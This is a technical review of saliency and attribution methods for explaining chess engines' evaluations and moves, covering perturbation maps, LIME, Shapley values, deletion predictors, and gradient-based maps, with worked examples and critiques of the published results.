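SARFA's numerical checks all used puzzles, and the paper's chess experiments ran mainly on Stockfish 10. In *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps*, a peer-reviewed paper for the IEEE Conference on Games, Fritz and Fürnkranz (2021) examined how SARFA behaves with different engines and types of position, and proposed changes to the algorithm.

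SARFA's formulas give good reason to expect problems both in comparing engines and in quiet positions. The scores depend on the scale of the Q-values, so a reader who compares a Stockfish map with a Leela map may be seeing only a difference in units. Quiet positions are a harder test than puzzles because several moves are often about equally good. A deletion then shifts the shares slightly among many moves, so neither Δp nor K carries much information.

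### LIME: fitting a simple model to many altered boards

Puri and colleagues suggested altering several pieces at once to get around the limits of deleting one piece at a time. One method they pointed to was LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016 to explain any classifier. LIME fits a small, readable model to the engine's behaviour around one position, rather than applying a formula to each deletion.

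1. Describe the position as a list of switches, one per piece. A switch is 1 if the piece is in place and 0 if it isn't.
2. Generate many altered positions by turning off random sets of switches.
3. Ask the engine for its output on each one, for example the Q-value of the chosen move.
4. Give each altered position a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the switches. The coefficient on a piece's switch is its importance.

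Written out, the linear model is g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where zᵢ is the switch for piece i, and the procedure chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2,$$

where f is the engine's output and π the weight of each altered position. LIME usually adds a penalty that keeps the number of nonzero coefficients small, so that a person can read the result.

Suppose the mate works as long as at least one of the two redundant bishops is there, and let the output be 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Deleting either bishop alone leaves the output at 1, so single deletions score both at zero. LIME also evaluates the board with both bishops gone, where the output drops to 0. If all four combinations carry the same weight, the fitted coefficient is 0.5 for each bishop, and both appear on the map.

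The result depends heavily on the weights, however. Suppose each missing piece multiplies a board's weight by a factor r, so that the original has weight 1, a board without one bishop has weight r, and a board without both has r². Each bishop's coefficient is then r/(1+r), which is 0.5 when r = 1 and 0.2 when r = 0.25. As r approaches zero, the coefficient also approaches zero, the value that single deletion gives. Nothing in chess determines r. A small r keeps the explanation close to the actual position but hides the redundancy, which shows up in the coefficients only when boards less like that position get more weight. On a board with six pieces missing, the engine's output may have little to do with why it chose its move in the original.

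LIME also requires choosing which output, f, to explain. If f is the Q-value of the chosen move, White's idle queen gets a coefficient of about nine pawns, which is the error SARFA was designed to remove. Using the move's softmax share as f would avoid this error. Because LIME samples the altered boards at random, two runs on the same position can give different maps unless the sample is large.

*Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, the thesis in the Debrecen archive that scores kings by moving them, adapts this procedure for personalised teaching of novices. It performed on par with the state of the art in a test on 102 puzzles. That result gives little reason to prefer either method, so the main argument for the adaptation is that it can score pieces SARFA has to skip.

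Moving a piece tests something different from deleting it, and the result depends on where the piece goes. In the position with the queen sacrifice on e8, if Black's king stands on h8 instead of g8, the sacrifice still works because Black's rook has to take the queen and White's rook recaptures with mate. The bishop on d3 covers h7, and Black's own pawn blocks g7. If the king stands on f8, it captures the recapturing rook, and the sacrifice loses. Averaging over many squares would show only that the king's position matters to some degree, while a player would rather know which squares matter.

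This technique only partly covers pinned pieces, the other gap in SARFA's maps. In the earlier example, the black knight pinned on c6 can be moved to d7 without exposing its king, but not to any square off the line between the white bishop and the king. Moving it to d7 tests whether it matters that the knight stands on c6, but doesn't measure what the knight contributes by being on the board at all.

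### PVCFA: following the engine's expected line

Each SARFA map covers a single position, even when the point of the move comes three moves later. Molinari's thesis *PVCFA* (2023), short for Principal Variation Context Feature Attribution, tries to include the later moves. The principal variation is the line an engine calculates as best play for both sides. PVCFA alters the pieces in the positions along this line and shows how they are involved in the whole sequence.

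In the back-rank mate, this could fix a mismatch between the result of deletion and a human's explanation. The expected line is queen to e8, rook takes queen, rook takes rook, mate. Black's rook has no effect on White's choice of first move, but it makes the second move of the line, so there is reason to show it on a map that covers the line.

Molinari claims that the exploration is mathematically faster than SARFA and describes it as "actionless". This may mean that the program evaluates each altered position once, without a separate search for every legal move. SARFA needs about 450 searches for one position with fourteen removable pieces and 30 legal moves. If this reading is right, the exploration needs only 90 evaluations for a line of six half-moves, with fifteen at each step.

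He also claims that the maps "objectively" carry more information than SARFA's. More information doesn't necessarily make a better explanation, and there is little evidence that it does here. The *PVCFA* repository contains results for the puzzles SARFA used, but its front page shows sample maps without scores. Three experts have labelled those puzzles, so it would be natural to compare the maps' AUC with SARFA's 0.92, although the labels cover only the pieces important for the first move.

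A more basic difficulty is that the principal variation is a single line, while the engine chose the move after examining millions of positions. A piece may stay idle throughout the expected line and still be the reason the move works, because it refutes a defence that the opponent therefore never plays. Removing a piece can also change the line itself. If White's bishop on d3 is removed, the engine no longer expects the same replies, so an evaluation further along the old line applies to a game that neither side would play.

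### From maps to words

Later work has largely moved to other forms of explanation. Spinnato's *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) keeps the maps but removes pieces in combinations, and it still cannot score the king. Other researchers now ask language models to explain moves in sentences. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a recent shift from commentary on given moves to systems that first predict a move and then give the reasoning behind it. These explanations concern the language model's own choice, so they would not explain why Stockfish chose a move.

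*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tests how well language models can explain why Stockfish 18 prefers one move to another. Each explanation names a "motif", a feature that a short program can detect on a board. The motif has to be true in positions that follow the better move and false in positions that follow the worse one. The model sees four positions of each kind, and the researchers then test its motif on 24 unseen positions. These include a third group of eight positions that come after a later mistake in the good continuation, so they look like the good positions but have lost the advantage. The motif's score is its accuracy on whichever of the three groups it does worst on. One model proposed "Black has a pawn on d6", which fitted the examples it had seen but was equally true after the mistake. Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly and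 29.6% when it chose from a library of motifs that it had built and tested beforehand.

Like SARFA's designers, Press and Golubev consulted chess players. Fifteen titled players gave 232 judgements on which of two explanations was better, and they preferred the one with the higher score 60.8% of the time, with a 95% interval from 49.8% to 71.5%. When two of them judged the same question, they agreed 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Players probably agree more easily on which pieces to mark in a tactical puzzle than on which of two explanations of a small advantage is better. Still, this result is a reason to want the agreement rate among Puri and colleagues' three experts, which they do not report.

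Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches the engine's internal reasoning. Their similar-looking positions could still be used to test attribution maps. If a map marks a guard as the reason for a move, it should give that guard a lower score in a similar position where the move no longer needs protection.

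## Dividing an evaluation among the pieces with Shapley values

LIME can give some credit to each of two redundant bishops, but the amount depends on a weighting the experimenter chooses. Shapley values replace this choice with a fixed rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. In chess, the participants are the pieces and the proceeds are the engine's evaluation.

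In October 2025, Spinnato applied Shapley values to individual pieces using SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a general method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. His maps explain the engine's evaluation, whereas SARFA's explain its choice of move. Each piece gets a positive number if it helps White and a negative one if it helps Black, and the numbers add up to the difference between the engine's evaluation and that of an even game.

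### From centipawns to a win probability

A Shapley value is an average over many altered boards, and centipawn scores are awkward to average. They have no upper limit, and the value of a forced mate in pawns is arbitrary. If a program counts a mate as 100 pawns, a mate on one board in ten adds ten pawns to the average, which is more than a queen is worth. Spinnato therefore converts every evaluation to a number between 0 and 1 with a logistic curve:

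$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.00368$$

Here s is the evaluation in centipawns from White's point of view. An evaluation of 0 becomes 0.5, and the curve flattens towards 0 and 1 as one side's advantage grows.

The curve comes from the chess site Lichess, which uses it to grade players' moves and based it on games among players rated 2300. Lichess explains that losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position but makes almost no difference in a game that is already won or lost. On the curve, the same 300 centipawns cost 0.25 from equality and 0.05 from +10. The effect on a lost queen, counted as nine pawns, is even larger:

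| Evaluation before | Evaluation after | Win probability before | Win probability after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +18 | +9 | 0.999 | 0.965 | 0.034 |
| +9 | 0 | 0.965 | 0.500 | 0.465 |
| 0 | −9 | 0.500 | 0.035 | 0.465 |

A nine-pawn drop in evaluation lowers the win probability almost fourteen times as much from equality as from +18. If White is two queens up, deleting either queen lowers it by only 0.034, so a deletion map shows almost nothing although the two queens together decide the game. In centipawns, each deletion would lower the evaluation by 900. Whether two pieces look redundant therefore depends partly on the unit of measurement.

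The "win probability" is better read as an expected score in which a draw counts half, since a board with only the two kings gets 0.5 although neither side can win. It also describes human players. Stockfish equates +1.00 with a 50% chance of winning, which means an expected score of about 0.75 if nearly all the other games end in draws, but the Lichess curve gives 0.59. A curve fitted to games between engines would turn the same Stockfish evaluations into different maps.

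### How each piece gets its share

To compute a piece's Shapley value, Spinnato's program removes single pieces and groups of pieces from the board and has the engine evaluate each resulting position.

1. Keep both kings where they are, along with the side to move and the castling rights. Call the number of other pieces n.
2. Choose a subset S of these n pieces, put only those on the board with the kings, and ask the engine for an evaluation. Convert it to a win probability, f(S).
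3. For each piece i, compare every subset that lacks i with the same subset plus i. The difference f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) is what the piece adds to that particular group.
4. Average these differences with the weights in the formula below, where N is the set of all n pieces and |S| the number of pieces in S.

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

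The weights are easier to understand as orders of arrival. Start with two bare kings, add the pieces one at a time in a random order, and note how much the win probability changes when piece i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Because every order starts from the bare kings and ends at the full position, the values always add up:

$$f(N)=0.5+\sum_i \varphi_i$$

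The base value of 0.5 is the evaluation of the bare kings.

Spinnato illustrates the calculation with a small endgame. White has the king on f3 and rooks on e4 and e3, Black has the king on c7 and the queen on c6, and White is to move. With three pieces besides the kings, there are eight boards to evaluate.

| Pieces besides the kings | White's win probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| Rook e4 | 0.983 |
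| Rook e3 | 0.980 |
| Queen c6 | 0.017 |
| Both rooks | 0.997 |
| Rook e4 and queen | 0.277 |
| Rook e3 and queen | 0.283 |
| All three | 0.500 |

The e4 rook raises the evaluation by 0.483 when it is placed first, 0.017 when only the other rook is already there, 0.260 when only the queen is there, and 0.217 when it is placed last. The first and last cases each have a weight of one third and the other two have one sixth each, which gives a weighted average of 0.28. The e3 rook also gets 0.28 and the queen gets −0.56. These values sum to zero, as they should, because the evaluation is 0.5 both with the three pieces and with only the kings. The deletion effects are 0.22, 0.22 and −0.50, which sum to −0.06.

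### Cost, sampling and illegal boards

The number of boards doubles with each extra piece. Fourteen non-king pieces give 16,384 boards, and the thirty at the start of a game give more than a billion. Spinnato uses at most 10,000 boards per position and estimates the average from a sample. He puts the practical limit at around 14 pieces besides the kings; a position of that size took about five minutes on an Apple M1 Pro computer. Most middlegames have more pieces than that, so their maps would be computed from a small fraction of the possible boards.

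Stockfish 17.1 also searched the altered boards for only 0.1 seconds, compared with five seconds for the original. It may miss a tactic in 0.1 seconds that it would find in five, so the difference in evaluation between the full board and a board with one piece missing can reflect the shorter search as well as the missing piece.

Removing pieces at random often produces an illegal position in which the side not to move is in check. SARFA skips such deletions, but calculating a Shapley value requires a number for every subset it uses. Spinnato's program first gives the move to the other side. If the position is still illegal, as it is when both kings are in check, the program assigns it 0.5, the value of a draw.

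Both repairs can distort the scores. Changing the side to move mixes the effect of the missing piece with the effect of losing a turn. The default of 0.5 can be far from any sensible evaluation. Suppose a position has five pieces besides the kings, and deleting one of them leaves an illegal board on which White is a queen up. The curve would give this board 0.965, but the program uses 0.5. The board has a weight of one fifth in the deleted piece's Shapley value, so the substitution alone shifts that value by 0.09. Spinnato intends the default to keep bias small, but he doesn't report how often the program needed it.

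### Why a Shapley value is not a deletion effect

Two simplified endgames show how different the two measures can be. In the first, White has two rooks against a bare king, and either rook is enough to win. In the second, White has a bishop and a knight against a bare king and needs both to force mate. In both endgames, Black can't capture anything, a win counts as 1, and a draw counts as 0.5.

| White's pieces | Neither on the board | Only one | Both | Shapley value of each | Deletion effect of each |
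|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooks | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bishop and knight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Two pieces can be added in only two orders. Whichever rook comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each rook averages 0.25. With the bishop and knight, the first piece adds nothing and the second adds 0.5, so each again averages 0.25. The two maps are therefore identical, but 0.25 overstates how much the evaluation drops when one rook is removed and understates the drop when the bishop or knight is removed.

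Deletion effects distinguish the two endgames, but they don't add up to White's advantage over an even game, which is 0.5 in both. They add up to 0 for the rooks and 1 for the bishop and knight. Shapley values always add up to the right total, but they can't show whether two pieces can replace each other or need each other. The program can calculate this for each pair from boards it has already evaluated, by taking the value with both pieces, subtracting the two values with one piece, and adding the value with neither. The result, which a map with one number per piece can't show, is −0.5 for the rooks and +0.5 for the bishop and knight.

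Spinnato's example has a pair of rooks very similar to the invented one. If Black's queen is absent from the start, the two white rooks have Shapley values of about 0.25 each, and deleting either one lowers the evaluation by less than 0.02.

Spinnato likewise warns that a piece's score does not directly correspond to the change its removal would cause, because the score reflects many configurations besides the one on the board. The effect of deleting the piece from the actual position is only one of the differences in the Shapley sum, with a weight of 1/n. With 14 pieces, it gets one fourteenth of the total weight, while half falls on boards that contain at most six of the other thirteen pieces. With this weighting, the explanations are "locally faithful", as Spinnato calls them, only in a loose sense.

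### What the published maps show

Spinnato's evidence is a set of positions he chose to illustrate chess themes. In one of them, both sides have a rook and four pawns, but Black's rook on b5 has little room to move and White's rook on b2 is active. White's rook gets 0.56 and Black's gets 0.32 (counted in Black's favour). Spinnato attributes the gap to the rooks' mobility, which is plausible because the curve alone would produce a much smaller gap. If each rook were worth five pawns and everything else on the board, counted as a single block, gave White a ten-pawn lead, the rooks would get 0.22 and 0.21.

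Black's rook also shows how much a Shapley value can differ from a deletion effect in a real position. White's win probability is already 0.975, so removing the rook can raise it by at most 0.025. The rook's Shapley value of 0.32 comes mostly from boards with fewer pieces, including boards without the pawns that restrict it. Because this value averages over boards where the rook is trapped and boards where it is free, it probably understates how bad the rook is in the actual position.

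A piece's score can also count against its own side. In a position that Black is winning, White has a rook on f3 behind a pawn on f4, and Black's king is on f7. The pawn gets about −0.16, because White mates on several of the boards without it. The score can help a player who hasn't noticed that the pawn blocks the rook. But without the pawn, the rook gives check, so if White was to move, the program has to give the move to Black before the engine can evaluate the board.

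Another example is less convincing. White has the king on e8, queen on e1, rook on c7, knight on a7 and pawn on b7, against Black's king on b8 and rook on a8. White mates in two, starting with queen to b4. The knight's Shapley value is only 0.02, and Spinnato presents it as a piece that a solver can largely ignore. In the line he gives, Black's rook takes the knight and White's rook mates on c8. But Black's king can take the rook on c7 instead. White's pawn then captures the rook on a8 and promotes to a second knight. This is mate only because the knight on a7 covers c6 and c8, so without the a7 knight, queen to b4 doesn't force mate in two.

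The value of 0.02 is reasonable as a share of the evaluation. White's queen and rook would win without the knight, just more slowly, and the win probability is nearly the same for a mate in two as for a longer win. The map is misleading when a solver uses it to explain a move, which is what SARFA was designed to do.

In two of Spinnato's positions, the best move is a king move, but the maps cannot score the king. Spinnato illustrates this limitation with one of them, from the game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, where White's best move was the quiet move Kg1.

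### Comparing Stockfish with Leela

Shapley values can also show where two engines disagree about the same position. Spinnato took a critical moment from a Stockfish-AlphaZero game published in 2018 and made one map with Stockfish and one with Leela. Stockfish gave White a win probability of 0.906, and Leela gave 0.671. The maps differ most clearly on White's rook on f6 and Black's queen on h8. Stockfish's map gives the rook 0.41 and the queen 0.30 in Black's favour, while Leela's map gives each 0.35.

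The values on each map have to add up to that engine's own evaluation, so the differences between the two maps must add up to the gap of 0.235 between the evaluations. That gap is spread over much of the board. The rook accounts for 0.06 of it and the queen for 0.05, so the two highlighted pieces explain less than half. The pieces whose values are too small for their own line in the charts together account for another 0.06.

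Some of the gap may not come from chess judgement. Lichess built its curve for Stockfish's centipawns, and Spinnato doesn't describe a separate conversion for Leela, whose centipawns may not mean the same thing. Both maps are also estimates from a sample, because the 16 pieces besides the kings form 65,536 subsets, but sampling error is probably not the main cause. If a piece's contribution typically varies by 0.3 from one order of arrival to the next, 600 orders give a standard error of about 0.012, well below the differences for the rook and the queen. Repeating the calculation with new samples would check this, but the paper reports no error bars.

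### PAWN: training a network to predict deletion effects

In their preprint *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) instead define a piece's value as the change in evaluation, in centipawns, when that piece is removed. They credit this definition to Spinnato, but his scores average such changes over many boards, and he warns against reading them as the effect of removing the piece.

A deletion map needs a separate search for every piece, so Tang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the result from the board. They had Stockfish 17 search positions from grandmaster games to depth 20, with and without each piece, and recorded the differences. The larger of their two datasets has 12,263,049 piece values from 533,540 positions, about 23 per position. Roughly 1% of the values are missing because deleting the piece left an illegal position or because Stockfish behaved inconsistently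 when it ran on several processor threads.

The predictor has two parts. One is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the board into 512 numbers and rebuild the board from them. The other takes those 512 numbers and the type, colour and square of one piece, and outputs that piece's value. For comparison, Tang and colleagues also trained simpler networks that received only the piece and its square.

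On games that the networks had not trained on, the best simple network was off by 78 centipawns on average and the full predictor by 65, an improvement of 16%. On a second dataset, made from Magnus Carlsen's games at all speeds, the errors were 83 and 73. Using information from the whole board evidently helps. For example, the full predictor values a black bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns when it faces a solid chain of white pawns and at 950 when it supports an attack. The simple networks have to give the bishop the same value, 539, in both positions.

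An error of 65 centipawns is still large for a map, since it is more than two fifths of the median deletion effect of a pawn in this dataset, about 154 centipawns. Shading all the pawns by their predicted values would often put them in the wrong order. The compressed board also leaves out whose turn it is. If a knight is attacked and undefended, deleting it has a small effect when the opponent is about to capture it and a large effect when its owner can still save it. The predictor gets the same input in both cases, so it gives the same prediction.

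Tang and colleagues derived a general scale from the median values for each type of piece, with the pawn set to 1. They compared it with grandmaster Larry Kaufman's values and those DeepMind derived from AlphaZero.

| Source | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 3.25 | 3.50 | 5.00 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Deletion effects in *PAWN* | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

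The knight and bishop match the established values, but the rook and queen are far too low. Tang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that this happens because Stockfish now ties its score to the chance of winning. Once a player has lost a knight's worth of material, further losses change the expected result less and less. The Lichess curve flattens in the same way, which is why losing a queen at +18 changes the expected result so little. This explanation works only if Stockfish's score also levels off in lopsided positions, since multiplying every score by the same constant would leave the ratios between pieces unchanged.

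They also say that their definition ignores interactions between pieces. Their network learns to predict what happens when one piece is removed, so for the two invented endgames a perfect predictor would give the rooks no credit and give the bishop and the knight full credit each.

### Shapley values for Stockfish's hand-made concepts

Shapley values can also divide an evaluation among concepts instead of pieces. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) used the thirteen terms of Stockfish's old handwritten formula as the concepts. Stockfish 14.1 still contained both that formula and a neural network, so they could measure how much of either one's evaluations each concept explained.

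They computed the concepts and both evaluations for 100,000 positions without search, then fitted a linear model to predict an evaluation from the concepts. They measured the model's quality by r², the share of the variation in the evaluations that it accounts for. A concept's Shapley value is the average gain in r² from adding that concept to some combination of the others, so it describes the evaluations across the whole dataset rather than the pieces in any one position.

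| Concept | Neural network | Handwritten formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (discount for endgames that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance (bonus for certain combinations of pieces) | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

Material matters most for both the formula and the network, but it matters less for the network, which gives more weight to passed pawns and to whether an endgame can be won. The largest difference is in king safety, whose value for the network is less than a quarter of its value for the formula.

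Shapley values should add up to the r² of the model that uses all the concepts. For the handwritten formula, the thirteen values add up to 1.000, and the full model's r² is 0.999. For the network, they add up to 0.749, but Pálsson and Björnsson report an r² of only 0.497 for a linear model with the same concepts and don't explain the discrepancy. The two figures may come from different fits, so the ranking of the concepts is safer to use than the exact values.

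The low value for king safety means only that this formula does little to predict the network's evaluations, not that the network ignores the king. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side was clearly better. The handwritten formula often overestimated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately, while the network judged the attack more realistically. They conclude that the network has probably found a different and better way to assess the king's safety.

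## Gradient and activation maps of chess networks

Deletion, LIME and Shapley methods change the board and record the engine's output. Gradient maps use the network's internals to measure how steeply its output rises or falls as each input number changes. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all of these slopes, whereas a Shapley map of the same position can need thousands of evaluations.

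Gradient maps work only on differentiable functions, meaning those smooth enough to have slopes. Leela's network is differentiable, but its tree search and Stockfish's search are not, because they select some moves and discard others. Gradient maps of either engine's network therefore explain the network without its search.

### What the slope at a square measures

Twelve piece planes of 64 squares make 768 inputs, each 0 or 1. Let x(p, q) be the input for piece type p on square q, and let f be the output to explain, such as the win probability or the logit of one move. The gradient map is

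$$g(p,q)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x(p,q)}.$$

If the mover has a knight on f3, the slope in the mover's knight plane gives the rate at which f would change if the 1 on f3 began to shrink. The other eleven planes hold a 0 on f3, and their slopes describe adding a small fraction of another piece on top of the knight. At an empty square, all twelve slopes describe adding a fraction of a piece. A large slope for a rook on an empty h7 means that adding a small fraction of a rook there would change the output, not that the network relies on h7 being empty.

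A board display has room for one number per square, so the twelve slopes at each square have to be reduced to one. *Visualise Heatmaps*, a notebook from the lczerolens package for studying Leela-format networks, does this in two ways for maia-1900, a convolutional network trained to imitate human players rated around 1900. The first map shows only the plane of the mover's knights. White has knights on d2 and f3 in the notebook's example position, so the numbers on the other 62 squares are slopes for knights that aren't there. The second map averages the twelve planes, which mixes the slope of the real piece with eleven hypothetical ones. If the knight's slope were 0.6 and the others −0.1 each, the average would be about −0.04, and the knight would appear to lower the output.

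tdhook's tutorial *Chess Value Saliency* also displays only the knight plane, this time for maia-1100, and describes the values as how much each square "contributes to the prediction". Black has one knight, on d4, and is to move. The network's preferred move is to take White's queen on c6. The number on c6 is the slope for a second black knight on that square. The slope for the queen is in another plane, which the tutorial doesn't draw.

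Both displays also scale the colours to the largest absolute value on the board, so a map with only tiny slopes looks as vivid as one with large slopes.

### Why a slope need not predict a deletion

Chess inputs are switches. Deleting a piece moves an input all the way from 1 to 0, while the slope describes only the first tiny step. Two invented functions of one input x show how far apart the two can be:

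| Function | f(0), piece absent | f(1), piece present | Deletion effect | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1/(1 + e^(5 − 10x)) | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.066 |
| B: 4 · max(0, x − 0.95) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |

Function A saturates, levelling off by x = 1, so its slope there is almost zero even though the whole output depends on the piece. Function B is steep at x = 1, but removing the piece lowers its output only a little. Deletion therefore scores A about five times as high as B, while the slope scores B sixty times as high as A. The same mismatch occurs for an empty square (x = 0), where A's slope is again 0.066 but adding the piece would raise the output by 0.987.

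Training does little to constrain a chess network's gradients, because each piece in the training positions is either fully present (x = 1) or fully absent (x = 0). Adding 3x(1 − x) to any function f(x) leaves its values at 0 and 1 unchanged, but raises the slope at 0 by 3 and lowers the slope at 1 by 3. Two networks could therefore give the same output for every legal position and still produce different gradient maps.

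Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, computes gradient maps of maia-1900 for a position where Black mates in two. The rook checks on e1, White's king goes to a2, and the rook mates on a1, protected by a bishop. The map for the logit of the best move looks sensible, with positive scores for the rook and the bishop and a negative one for White's king. The map for the win probability also gives White's queen a high positive score, which Poupart explains by noting that Black's knight can capture it. If that score is the slope in the queen's own plane, slightly increasing the queen's input value would raise Black's predicted win probability, and the linear prediction is that deleting the queen would hurt Black. On the board, the mate works just as well without the queen, and Black would face one fewer enemy piece. Poupart calls the predictive power of these maps limited, though he thinks they can give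 basic insights.

The mating line also fits the position in the tdhook tutorial, where maia-1100's top move is to capture the queen. If the positions are the same, a map of the weaker network's "best move" explains a move that misses a forced mate.

The gradient of a single move's logit can be large even if all the logits rise together, so it can highlight the idle queen that SARFA was designed to exclude. Taking the gradient of the difference between two moves' logits avoids this. In the lczerolens notebook's position, the three highest-scoring moves have scores of 10.60, 10.55 and 10.30, and a map of the first score alone gives little idea of why the first move scored higher than the second.

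### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Multiplying each slope by its input is a simple way to get one number per piece. The product is 0 wherever the input is 0, so only one of the twelve piece planes can contribute at an occupied square, and empty squares always score zero in these planes. Deletion has the same limit. At an occupied square, the product is a straight-line estimate of the effect of deleting the piece, and it has the same error as in the table. For function A, it gives 0.066 instead of 0.987.

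Leela's input includes the current board and seven earlier ones, so a knight that has stood on f3 for all eight boards has a 1 in eight planes. Estimating the effect of removing it from every board therefore requires adding eight products. The averaged map in the lczerolens notebook covers only the twelve planes of the current board.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, deals with saturation by taking slopes along a whole path. The experimenter chooses a baseline input b, moves in a straight line from b to the actual input x, and averages the slopes on the way:

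$$IG_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For function A with a baseline of 0, this gives exactly 0.987. With many inputs, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), much as Shapley values add up to the difference between the evaluations of the full position and the bare kings.

Integrated gradients follows a path through boards that cannot exist. With an all-zero baseline, every piece is half present at the halfway point. The network never saw such an input in training, but the scores depend on its behavior there. Suppose a win needs both a bishop (x₁) and a knight (x₂), so the output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The functions x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ both give the correct output on all four real boards. Integrated gradients gives each piece 1/2 for the first function, but gives the bishop 2/3 and the knight 1/3 for the second. Shapley values,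 which use only real boards, give each piece 1/2 for both functions.

The choice of baseline also has no obvious answer in chess. An all-zero input has no kings, so it isn't a legal position. Averaging many positions instead gives the frequency of each piece on each square, perhaps 0.4 for the mover's king on g1. If the king stands elsewhere, the factor (x − b), the input minus the baseline, is −0.4 for the king on g1, so g1 can get a score even when it is empty. That score measures the king's absence compared with the average position.

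### Integrated gradients on an AlphaZero-style network

The most developed use of integrated gradients in chess measures the contribution of whole input planes. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023, conference version 2024), Czech, Blüml and colleagues extended the input of an AlphaZero-style network from 39 planes to 52. They removed the planes for colour and move number and added others, including a mask of all of each player's pieces, the material difference, and the pieces giving check. They then computed each plane's contribution to the value output, averaged over positions, with the mean of the validation inputs as the baseline.

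The piece planes dominated the standard input, and the two player masks had the most influence among the new planes. Move history and colour appeared to matter little. Czech and colleagues cite their second chart for this, but that chart covers the extended input, from which they had removed the colour plane, so it can't show how much colour matters.

The king planes also scored low, but the researchers warn that this may be misleading because a king is always present and its position can help or hurt. Positive and negative contributions cancel in the averages, so a plane that adds 0.2 in half the positions and subtracts 0.2 in the other half scores zero. This is partly why the averages are small. In the conference version, Czech and colleagues plot them on scales of only ±0.010 for the standard input and ±0.002 for the extended one, while the value itself runs from −1 to 1.

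An attribution score for a single input plane doesn't correspond to any change on the board, because the new planes are computable from the old ones. Removing a knight, for example, would alter the knight plane, the player mask and the material counts at once. Training networks with and without the new planes gives better evidence that they help. The network with the extended input was 96.7 ± 30.4 Elo stronger, which corresponds to about 64% of the points in a match between the two. This result supports the new planes as a group but doesn't confirm the ranking among them.

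Czech and colleagues also drew maps over the squares for two endgames with opposite-coloured bishops, this time with an all-zero baseline. One came from a 1971 game between Miller and Saidy, in which White resigned in a drawn position. The standard network rated the position −0.49 for White and the extended network −0.23, closer to the correct 0. Czech and colleagues credit the player masks and the new value output with significantly better evaluations of such endgames. In their table of fifteen drawn positions, the extended network is closer to zero in eight and further away in seven. The average error falls from 0.447 to 0.399, so the masks' high attribution accompanies a modest and uneven gain.

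### GradCAM: shading from a late layer

GradCAM, introduced by Selvaraju and colleagues in 2017, takes its map from a late convolutional layer instead of the input. Such a layer holds a number of channels A₁, A₂ and so on, each an 8×8 grid of internal values. GradCAM gives every channel a weight, the average slope of the output over the channel's 64 cells, and adds the channels up:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{64}\sum_q \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k(q)} \qquad M(q)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k(q)\Big)$$

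In networks that process photographs, the late layers have far fewer cells than the image has pixels, which makes GradCAM maps blurry. Chess networks usually keep the 8×8 grid throughout, so the map has one value per square, but each value can reflect pieces anywhere on the board. Each 3×3 convolution lets a cell draw on its immediate neighbours, so after seven of them the cell for a1 can depend on a piece on h8. A network with 20 residual blocks (units of two convolutions each) performs more than 30 further convolutions after that. A highlighted e4 means only that the values stored there in a late layer push the output up. The original formula also sets negative sums to zero, which hides squares that count against the output.

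Hammersborg and Strümke made GradCAM maps of Leela-type networks but doubted that the unshaded pieces were irrelevant. GradCAM's formula supports their doubt, since an unshaded piece may have affected the network's activations on other squares, but they offered it as a judgement and did not measure it. It is also unclear which network the maps show. The text refers to the Leela models with 20 residual blocks, while the caption refers to the models they trained for their own method, which uses a mask to hide inputs from a copy of the network. Gradient maps have also done poorly in tests on Breakthrough, a simpler board game, so doubt about such maps is not limited to GradCAM.

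### The randomised-weights check

Hammersborg and Strümke also cite Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), whose *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced the test that Huber and colleagues later ran on Atari agents. The experimenter randomises the network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

On image classifiers, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, did worst on the test. Its maps hardly changed, because they mostly traced the outlines in the picture. Plain gradients and plain GradCAM passed, so the paper is weak support for distrusting GradCAM, which is what Hammersborg and Strümke use it for.

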